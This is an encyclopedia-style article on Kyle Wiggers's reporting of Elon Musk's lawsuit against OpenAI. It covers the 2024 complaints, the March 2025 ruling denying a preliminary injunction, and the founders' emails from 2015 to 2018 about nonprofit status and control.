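# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on the Musk v. OpenAI lawsuit and its court filings

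## Kyle Wiggers, the lawsuit and OpenAI's nonprofit structure

Kyle Wiggers is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the news site VentureBeat and then for TechCrunch, where Wiggers reported on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk among its founders and early funders. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose for which Musk gave the money. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt OpenAI's corporate conversion during the case, and in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations.

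Wiggers was a senior staff writer at VentureBeat before starting at TechCrunch on 28 March 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, on the trade site Talking Biz News). TechCrunch promoted Wiggers from senior reporter to AI editor in March 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). On 6 June, Roush reported in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch* (2025) that Wiggers would leave the following week for a communications job. That was about eleven months before the verdict, so Wiggers's coverage dates from the stage when news of the case came from filings, before any witness testified.

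Four TechCrunch reports on those filings are relevant, but only two can safely be attributed to Wiggers. An index of bylines lists Wiggers as the author of the 30 November 2024 report on Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from doing something until the court decides the case. It also lists Wiggers for an April 2025 report on a brief from former OpenAI employees. The other two bylines are unconfirmed. The report of 15 November 2024 covered the founders' emails, and Capacity Media's *OpenAI, Tesla mulled buying Cerebras* credited TechCrunch with picking them up first. The report of 27 December 2024 covered a brief from Encode, a nonprofit that had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in California. PhoneArena's *Nonprofit group Encode now supports Musk's efforts to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* drew on that report. Both articles credit TechCrunch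 rather than Wiggers, though Wiggers was on the beat at the time and could plausibly have written the two reports. The rest of this section relies on the court filings and other outlets' reporting, not on the text of Wiggers's articles.

### From charity to capped-profit company

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders to pay, and its directors must use its assets for the purposes in its founding papers. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted OpenAI's papers, under which the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Its specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it would "seek to open source technology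 for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" qualify the open-source commitment, while the commitment on private gain is unconditional. This difference matters when either side invokes the founding mission as a single promise.

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, added a capped-profit company, which let outside investors earn returns up to a limit while the nonprofit kept control. The company used a slightly older legal entity, the partnership OpenAI, L.P., which Musk and Zilis (2024), in *Verified First Amended Complaint*, date to September 2018, when it was named SummerSafe, L.P. By the time of the lawsuit, the plaintiffs could name twenty entities that OpenAI owned and controlled, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, as reported in the Bangkok Post's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against OpenAI*.

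In late 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares in the new corporation, according to PhoneArena. This went much further than the 2019 change. When a charity's board controls a company, it can reject a profitable plan that conflicts with the charity's purpose. If the charity only owns shares, it can vote them and spend the proceeds, but such decisions belong to the company's directors, who also have to consider investors.

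Musk and Zilis wrote of the "wholescale conversion of OpenAI, Inc. into a for-profit entity", meaning the charity itself, while OpenAI spoke only of its subsidiary. "We're turning our existing for-profit arm into a Public Benefit Corporation", the company said in a statement that CNBC carried in April 2025. It correctly pointed out that xAI, Musk's own AI company and a Nevada public benefit corporation, had the same structure. OpenAI's wording is more accurate about which legal entity would change form, but it leaves out the nonprofit's loss of control, which was behind much of the dispute.

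### Two lawsuits and an amended complaint

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in California's Superior Court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement". He argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that OpenAI had in effect privatized it for Microsoft's benefit. As a remedy, he wanted OpenAI to go back to publishing its research. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the agreement was "a fiction Musk has conjured", as Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (2024). They also warned that if the case reached discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, the evidence would show that Musk had supported a for-profit OpenAI under his own control.

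Musk withdrew the state case in mid-2024, before it got that far. Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit* described his reasons as undisclosed. On 5 August he filed a new complaint in federal court in Northern California, where the case went to Gonzalez Rogers.

On 14 November Musk's lawyers replaced the August complaint with a larger one. The new complaint had 107 pages and 26 claims, up from 83 pages and 15 claims, according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). Musk and Zilis gave three reasons for amending. They alleged that the conversion, which the August version had only anticipated, was now under way, with investment banks negotiating Microsoft's stake and a two-year deadline to finish. They also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft were extracting promises from investors not to fund rivals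 such as xAI, and that OpenAI's safety practices had gone from "shambolic" to harmful, with researchers resigning and whole safety teams gone.

The amendment also changed who was fighting whom. Two plaintiffs joined Musk:

- xAI, which competes with OpenAI
- Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, by then an executive at Musk's company Neuralink and the mother of three of Musk's children

The original defendants included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. The new defendants were Microsoft; Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had also sat on OpenAI's board; Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had held a non-voting seat on that board; and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California. Musk's lawyers named Bonta as a nominal defendant because California law required the attorney general to take part in one of the claims, over self-dealing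 by directors, and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

Most of the 26 claims have little to do with OpenAI's mission. Eight are brought under antitrust and related competition statutes, two under the federal racketeering law, and others allege false advertising or interference with contracts. The mission dispute is mainly in claim 20, breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated property only for the charitable purpose the donor intended. The contract and fraud claims partly overlap with claim 20 because they also depend on what Altman and Brockman promised Musk. The effort to stop OpenAI from going for-profit is therefore a small part of the complaint, though the judge thought it the most urgent part.

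With so many plaintiffs and claims, the court had to decide for each claim which plaintiffs had standing, meaning the right to bring it. Standing depends on the plaintiff's own injury or legal interest. Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and Zilis in March 2023. xAI had never been involved with the charity and was complaining as a competitor. Musk and Zilis tried to get around part of this problem by suing "derivatively", which means asserting OpenAI's own rights on its behalf against the people who ran it.

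### What Musk gave

Musk's best route to standing on the charitable claim was as a donor, though sources differ on how much he gave. Gonzalez Rogers wrote of "undisputed $44+ million donations". Fortune (2025), reporting on a hearing that February, cited Musk's lawyer as saying he gave about $45 million between OpenAI's founding and 2018. The second figure appears to be the same total rounded up.

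Accounts of the case also give a figure of $38 million, which is harder to explain. The lower number could come from a narrower count, such as one that includes only cash, but this is a guess. The judge's order does not break the donations down by date or kind, and the reason for the gap is unconfirmed.

Whether Musk invested or donated the money matters more than a difference of a few million dollars in the total. Fortune, like many outlets, wrote that he had "invested" it. An investor would have received a stake in the company, but Musk gave to a charity and got no shares, so his lawsuit had to rely on promises and trust law rather than an owner's rights. At the injunction stage, the parties disputed whether the money came with conditions, not how much he gave. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, apart from emails, no contract or gift document set out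 terms.

### Allegations, exhibits, briefs and rulings

A reporter covering a case like this one works from documents that look alike but carry very different weight. Law360 attached sixteen to its coverage of the injunction dispute, including the complaint, the motion, the replies from OpenAI and Microsoft, submissions from outsiders and the judge's opinion. An accurate news story can quote any of them, but what a quotation proves depends on which document it came from.

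Musk's complaint is a set of allegations. It was "verified", meaning that the plaintiffs swore to it, but it was still one side's account, written to persuade. In the opening sentence, they call OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon". Some of the claims are explicitly second-hand. The plaintiffs assert "on information and belief" that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft held significant interests in OpenAI's for-profit network, a phrase lawyers use for something the writer believes but cannot yet show. Allegations repeated in a judge's order can also be mistaken for findings. Early in her order, Gonzalez Rogers writes that Altman and Brockman took advantage of Musk's altruism "in order to lure him into funding the venture", but she introduces the passage as a summary of what the plaintiffs allege.

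Exhibits are the documents that the parties attach to support their allegations, such as the founders' emails and the incorporation papers. They are better evidence than the allegations because they show what people wrote at the time. In June 2015, for example, Altman emailed Musk a plan for OpenAI that included making it a nonprofit, and Musk answered "Agree on all". The exchange is good evidence that both wanted a nonprofit that summer. Whether it bound anyone to keep OpenAI a nonprofit depends on the law and the context, and the side that submitted the email also chose which documents to leave out.

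News articles carry less weight as evidence, even when they are accurate. xAI submitted articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal to support the claim about investors. Gonzalez Rogers gave them little weight, calling newspaper articles "classic hearsay". Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, and courts object to it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Courts may consider hearsay when deciding on a preliminary injunction, so the judge did not have to ignore the articles. But she wanted sworn evidence from an investor, and xAI could not produce a declaration from any investor confirming its theory. The founders' emails are stronger evidence, since US rules generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against that opponent. By the same reasoning, a TechCrunch story about an email would have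 carried less weight in court than the email itself.

People who are not parties to a lawsuit can inform the court through an amicus brief, usually filed with its permission. Encode asked for that permission in December 2024 in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), and the court accepted the brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another post on the forum, *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*, reproduces the footnote in which the judge refused the former employees' brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues before her. An amicus brief is for argument, and facts come in through witnesses and exhibits, which the other side can test. That applies even to what the employees had seen from the inside, which was the reason to listen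 to them.

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission also made a submission, supporting Musk's side on the law about people who sit on the boards of competing companies, as described in Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, took this as a sign of how seriously regulators regarded the defendants' misconduct, but agreeing on what a law means is not the same as finding that anyone broke it.

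Only rulings decide legal questions, and a ruling on a preliminary injunction decides only some of them. The judge estimates who will probably win, without a trial and on what Gonzalez Rogers called "a cursory record." She settles some points for good, such as whether a plaintiff has standing for a particular claim. On others, including whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, she makes a prediction that a fuller record could overturn.

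## The request to halt OpenAI's conversion, and the ruling

On 29 November 2024, two weeks after expanding the complaint, Musk's lawyers asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI's conversion until the case ended. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024) relied on the few of the 26 claims for which they believed "the public record alone" showed illegal conduct. They filed before discovery, so their evidence was largely Musk's emails, press reports and published interviews.

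The Decoder credited TechCrunch for news of the motion, while AFP's *Elon Musk asks US court again to block OpenAI’s for-profit conversion* (2024) credited CNBC. The Decoder also repeated an argument that takes up a single sentence of the motion, where Musk's lawyers predict that at its current rate of spending OpenAI "will likely lack sufficient funds to pay damages" if Musk wins. This supports the request for an injunction because courts rarely grant one when money could make up for the loss later, and it could not if OpenAI were unable to pay. But the lawyers gave no figures for OpenAI's cash, and elsewhere in the motion they put the company's valuation at $157 billion after an oversubscribed funding round. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention the argument in her ruling.

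The lawyers asked her to bar the defendants, for as long as the case lasted, from:

- making or enforcing agreements not to invest in OpenAI's competitors, such as xAI
- sharing board members between Microsoft and OpenAI, or benefiting from information gained that way
- converting OpenAI, Inc. to a for-profit, or transferring its material assets, including intellectual property
- causing OpenAI, Inc. to do business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest

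Toberoff and Parkkinen wanted the ban on self-dealing to also cover new funding for OpenAI's for-profit companies, so it could have cut off OpenAI's main source of money before any trial.

### What Musk had to show

To get a preliminary injunction under the US Supreme Court's test, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favors the plaintiff, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that a later judgment could not put right.

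The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also allows a "sliding scale", on which a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker one on another. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardship tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor, irreparable harm is likely, and the injunction is in the public interest. Musk's lawyers argued that they met either standard.

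OpenAI filed its opposition on 13 December. It also published emails and text messages to argue that Musk had once backed a for-profit OpenAI, Reuters reported in *OpenAI fires back at Elon Musk bid to block for-profit conversion* (2024). In the brief, its lawyers called the motion "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", according to Law360.

### The February 2025 hearing

Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 February 2025 and told both sides that she would probably deny it. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) is the fullest account of the three-hour hearing. She had last granted a preliminary injunction in 2020, in Epic Games' case against Apple, but only in part and with a trial within eight months. Toberoff, by contrast, suggested trying this case in late 2026 or early 2027. She also objected to the scope of the request, telling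 him, "Your [proposed] language would effectively have me running the business".

The judge called it "a stretch" to claim irreparable harm in a dispute of "billionaires versus billionaires", and was surprised that anyone would give $45 million "on a handshake". But Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn’t stopped*, also quote her as saying, "It is plausible that what Mr. Musk is saying is true". She expected a jury to hear him testify.

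### The boycott claim

In a 16-page order on 4 March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied all four requests for quite different reasons.

Musk and xAI alleged that in October 2024 OpenAI had made investors promise not to fund its rivals. Under antitrust law, a group boycott is illegal regardless of its effects, but only if competitors agreed with one another. Toberoff and Parkkinen offered two versions of such an agreement. In one, OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete in AI products, agreed to cut off xAI's capital. In the other, OpenAI pressured the investors, who then agreed among themselves. The lawyers inferred this second agreement by reasoning that no investor would give up the chance to back a rival unless the others did the same.

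Gonzalez Rogers first removed Musk from the claim because any injury was xAI's, not his. She then found no direct evidence of an agreement between competitors, and did not discuss the inference about investors' interests. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI did not prove that the two had colluded. She accepted that OpenAI might have a legitimate reason to prefer investors who backed it alone, since they would see confidential information that a rival could exploit.

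xAI had not denied raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. Law360 reported that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had told the court that a boycotted company's ability to find money elsewhere is no defense to a claim that the boycott is illegal. But an injunction also requires irreparable harm, and it is hard to show that a company is being deprived of capital when it has just raised that much.

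### Newspaper articles as hearsay

xAI's main evidence for the boycott was the three newspaper articles to which the judge gave little weight. Her objection was to the form of the evidence, and she made no finding that the reporters had got anything wrong. She took the same view of a declaration from xAI's own chief financial officer, who repeated what unnamed investors had told him. He was under oath, but the investors were not. xAI had also submitted that declaration too late, with its reply.

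OpenAI's evidence partly supports the articles. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ordered a sworn statement from Altman, in which he denied telling any investor that a place in the funding round depended on staying away from rivals. But he said certain investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. So OpenAI had set a condition about rivals, and the dispute was over what an investor would lose by breaking it. Gonzalez Rogers took no position on who was right.

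The articles would not have been enough to win the injunction even if they were completely accurate. xAI needed proof of an agreement, and the articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor.

The episode suggests that news about filings should be read with some care. A journalist's account of the motion is good evidence of what Musk's lawyers alleged, and anyone can check it against the document, but it doesn't make the allegation any more likely to be true. The Decoder cited TechCrunch for the filing and Reuters for earlier news of the investor restriction. These are not fully independent sources for the restriction, because xAI's exhibits included a Reuters article and the filing was partly repeating the press.

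### Board seats and self-dealing

Two more requests failed on standing, which left the underlying conduct unjudged.

The Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at once. Hoffman sat on both boards from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton, the Microsoft employee, was a non-voting observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. At the hearing, the judge had said that Templeton "actually should not be there", Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

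By the time Musk's lawyers added the claim in November 2024, though, Hoffman and Templeton had both left. The lawyers relied on cases in which a defendant could not escape a lawsuit by stopping the conduct, and the federal agencies had supported them on this. Gonzalez Rogers said those cases were different because they concern mootness, which is whether a properly filed claim can continue after the conduct stops. Musk first had to show standing, which requires a present or imminent injury when the plaintiff files. His August complaint came within a month of Templeton's departure but did not include the claim. News articles about Hoffman's unhappiness at leaving did not show that he was about to return. She dismissed the claim without separately addressing the lawyers' argument that Microsoft could still use what it had learned.

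The self-dealing request was about Altman's other investments. Toberoff and Parkkinen listed nine transactions or plans, including a $51 million chip contract with Rain AI and a content deal with Reddit that they alleged had raised the value of Altman's shares by hundreds of millions of dollars. Under California law, the attorney general can sue over self-dealing at a charity. The only others who can are the corporation's members, directors and officers and anyone the attorney general authorizes, and only if the attorney general is part of the case. Musk and Zilis argued that they qualified as former members, but the judge held that they did not. They had also asked the attorney general for authorization and had not received an answer.

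Under the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, the directors are the members, and membership ends "immediately" when a director leaves. Musk and Zilis had both left the board before they sued, which made the argument difficult from the start. As a result, nobody tested the allegations against Altman at this stage, and the ruling is not evidence that the transactions were proper.

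### The charitable trust: a "toss-up"

Only the request to stop the conversion itself depended on the strength of Musk's case. OpenAI challenged his standing here too, but Gonzalez Rogers found it sufficient "for purposes of this motion", because the law now tends to let a person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The remaining question was whether Musk had created such a trust.

Toberoff and Parkkinen relied on a 2005 California case about a donor who gave $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. The university had accepted the donor's conditions, and the court let the donor sue when the university did not meet them. The lawyers called Musk's gifts "in no material way different", but Musk, unlike the UCLA donor, had only emails. Their clearest evidence of a condition was an email from September 2017. They said he gave at least $10.275 million more in cash after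 that email, which is less than a quarter of the $44 million. If the condition dates only from then, it may not cover most of his gifts.

The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of such commitments, and called the emails "highly suggestive". She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She considered his chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough to justify halting the conversion.

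Her reasoning is least developed at this point. A toss-up sounds like a serious question, which is the kind of claim the sliding scale exists for. She described the scale early in the order but did not explain why this claim fell short of it. Most likely, she treated the other three factors as "derivative of, and dependent on, the first", so they could not make up for the weakness of the claim when nobody had yet shown that a trust existed.

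### The passages that favored Musk

Gonzalez Rogers went through those factors anyway, and on the assumption that a trust existed, all of them favored Musk.

On the public interest, the judge cited OpenAI's incorporation papers, which state a charitable purpose and bar private gain. She wrote that the public would benefit from an injunction to the extent that a transfer to a for-profit structure put those aims at risk. She did not quote the stronger language of the certificate in OpenAI's registration, which makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes and requires any assets left at dissolution to go to another charitable, educational or religious nonprofit or to a government. Those terms restrict where the value can go, but they do not obviously stop the charity from selling property at a fair price, and they do not give a donor the right to enforce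 them.

On the balance of hardship, the judge saw "no inequity" in temporarily preserving OpenAI's corporate form, given that Altman and Brockman had committed not to use it to enrich themselves. Her condition was that the case move quickly.

The judge's finding on harm is the most striking, because a month earlier she had called the claim a stretch. Musk's lawyers had complained that OpenAI raised tax-subsidized money, used it to develop technology and then moved the technology into for-profit companies. She restated this as an objection to people taking a tax deduction for gifts that a nonprofit then converts to for-profit use, and the lawyers agreed. She then agreed that using public money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm".

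OpenAI's tax history lends some support to that finding. In its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, OpenAI wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", as quoted in ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. But the finding doesn't fit the legal test well, because the test concerns harm to the plaintiff, and lost tax revenue harms the public. The finding therefore supports action by an attorney general at least as well as it supports Musk.

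### Musk's offer to buy the assets

Six days after the hearing, Musk complicated his own position by offering $97.375 billion for OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of investors. *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) reports that, in a four-page letter, the bidders promised cash, demanded access to OpenAI's records and staff, and left the final price open to negotiation. OpenAI's lawyers submitted the letter to the court. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

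OpenAI argued that Musk could not oppose any transfer of the charity's assets while trying to buy them. Musk's lawyers told the judge that the letter was "entirely irrelevant". In a separate filing, they wrote that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the conversion, but that otherwise the charity "must be compensated by what an arms-length buyer will pay for its assets". Silicon Republic's *Musk says he’ll withdraw OpenAI bid if it doesn’t go private* (2025) credited TechCrunch with reporting that filing.

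Gonzalez Rogers wrote in a footnote that she did not need to consider the offer, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". She did not elaborate, but it is fairly clear why: Musk had asked her to block any transfer of material assets because the damage would be irreversible, and then proposed such a transfer himself, at a price. His side had a partial answer, which was that the charity would receive the money under his offer, so he could consistently object to a conversion that paid it too little. But a court can usually correct a price afterwards. The offer may have been more useful outside the courtroom. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail in his attempt to block OpenAI’s* that state attorneys general could use it as a benchmark for what the nonprofit should receive.

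### Who won?

Several legal experts thought the order was better for Musk than the result suggested. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the judge saw "potential merit in Musk's claim" but needed more evidence. Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, called the ruling "a big win" because a pending trial would make it harder for OpenAI to go ahead. Meyer quoted his remarks from an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School was more doubtful and told Meyer that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert.

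The order supports a narrower reading than "a big win". The test for an injunction required Gonzalez Rogers to discuss the public interest and the balance of hardship, and she made her conclusions on both depend on the existence of a trust. If OpenAI had promised Musk that it would stay a nonprofit, it would be fair to hold it to that until trial. She did not find that the conversion was wrong. The request failed because the promise was not proved, not because Musk lacked standing, so the order does not imply that he was right but not entitled to sue.

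OpenAI's account was one-sided in the other direction. In a statement on 14 March, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the decision and quoted the judge's finding that Musk had not "demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits". It left out the start of that sentence, where she gave her reason, that the trust question "remains a toss-up". The company also said there was "no non-profit 'conversion' in the cards", since the nonprofit would continue and hold a stake in the new corporation. It was right that the court had dismissed some claims. The judge dismissed the board-overlap and self-dealing claims and removed Musk from the boycott claim, which xAI could still pursue. Meyer's count of three complete dismissals was therefore too high.

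Musk's most concrete gain was the offer of an early trial. Gonzalez Rogers thought the full case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028, but she was willing to try the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025 if the parties put the rest on hold. Both sides accepted a faster schedule and proposed December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reports that in April she chose 16 March 2026 instead.

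The delay mattered because OpenAI was now free to restructure in the meantime. It finished restructuring on 28 October 2025, on terms that the attorneys general had helped shape, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) told the court that Musk's motion had targeted "an early version" of the deal.

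## The founders' emails and the 2026 trial

Gonzalez Rogers called it a toss-up whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The answer depended mostly on emails between OpenAI's founders. The emails became public in three batches, and each time one side chose what to release.

On 5 March 2024, five days after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) published a few of the founders' emails in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, to show that Musk had agreed it needed a for-profit business and had left when he could neither control that business nor merge it with Tesla. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, also noted that he insisted OpenAI raise "billions". The second batch, which Musk's side filed as exhibits to the amended complaint of November 2024, supported his claim that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit. On 13 December,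 the day it opposed the injunction, OpenAI (2024) replied with a much longer post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Engadget, in *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*, saw this as a second attempt at what the March post had done.

The online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the three batches in date order, which makes it easier to see what each side cut.

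### A nonprofit to compete with Google

Altman first proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", and the staff would get "startup-like compensation".

A month later, Altman sent a more specific plan, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". A foundation would own the technology, and a group of five, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it "for the good of the world" when that was unclear. Researchers would get equity from Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman did not promise to open-source everything, and expected "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source.

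By 20 November Musk was less sure, writing that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and suggesting "a standard C corp (an ordinary American company with shareholders) with a parallel nonprofit". But on 8 December, the day the founders incorporated OpenAI, he sent Altman a draft announcement that described it as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". OpenAI's December post includes the November email but not the draft.

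In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, told Musk that it would make sense to be "less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". The exchange is strong evidence against Musk's first lawsuit, which sought to make OpenAI publish its research again. OpenAI quoted the exchange in March 2024 but cut the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he called sharing everything the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes".

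Musk worried about recruitment because of DeepMind, Google's AI lab. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". When Brockman asked what to pay researchers, Musk told him to offer more. That April, in a comment for The New York Times, Musk wrote that power over AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. In 2017 his co-founders made the same argument against him.

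### The 2017 talks on control

By July 2017 the founders thought they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. Sutskever thought AGI could eventually be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. On 13 July Brockman told Zilis, then Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August, after OpenAI's system beat top players at the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was "time to make the next step" and called the win "the triggering event".

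The founders could not agree on who would be in charge. In late August Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever's one firm demand was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. A message of 4 September described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the shares. OpenAI's post attributes the message to Zilis, while the compilation attributes it to Brockman.

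On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI's summary quotes this only up to "company", although the post prints the full email further down. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. At 16, his investment round would come with four seats, giving him the 25% influence he called his minimum. Two days later his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

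On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiations had shown them that control was "extremely important" to him. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it should not create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

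They had doubts about Altman too. They had not been able to "fully trust" his judgments, because they did not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much and his stated reasons kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

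Musk answered nine minutes later that they could do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had "made a firm commitment to stay", and that otherwise he was "a fool" providing free funding for a startup. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else.

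### Tesla and Musk's departure

The nonprofit still needed money, so in January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk rejected the idea on January 31 as a threat to OpenAI's credibility. He thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of either OpenAI, funded by donations, or AI work at Tesla.

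Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, then suggested in an email that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He thought revenue from self-driving vehicles could fund AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it "exactly right". According to OpenAI, its staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board that February.

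Sutskever and Brockman had objected in September to buying Cerebras, a chip startup, through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximize its shareholders' returns. The same objection applied more strongly to moving all of OpenAI into Tesla. Musk's support for the merger is also hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI's work must stay inside a charity.

### A condition, or a bid for control?

Musk's lawyers argued that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. The 2015 emails are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. They show that he expected to fund a nonprofit, as most donors to a charity do, but he did not write that his money depended on OpenAI staying one. The email of 20 September 2017 is much better evidence because it links funding to a demand.

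Even that email is ambiguous. On a literal reading, Musk required a commitment "to stay" before he would pay again, and he complained about funding people who might leave to found a startup. The founders' replies do suggest they thought he wanted a nonprofit. But OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever never accepted the terms Zilis brought them in October, which were two more board seats for Musk, a promise not to quit for some time and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. If Musk kept giving anyway, either he relied on their general assurances or he dropped the condition.

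OpenAI argued that Musk accepted a for-profit and objected only because he wouldn't run it. The evidence for this is very strong for July to mid-September 2017, and includes his own emails and a company registered on his instructions. But the argument doesn't explain his email of 20 September, in which he said the earlier offer was "no longer on the table". Musk could have wanted a for-profit in August and insisted on a nonprofit by late September, so both sides could be right about different periods.

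A written gift agreement would have settled most of this. It could have specified whether a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company met the gift's condition, whether the condition applied to money already given, how long it lasted, and whether a breach meant returning the money. The emails don't settle any of these questions. They also cannot establish whether OpenAI followed its charter, because a donor's approval of a for-profit would not release a charity's directors from their duties.

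### Brockman's journal

The most revealing new exhibits before the trial were notes Brockman kept in 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained them in discovery and quoted extracts in a filing. In January 2026, OpenAI published longer passages in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to show what the lawyers had omitted.

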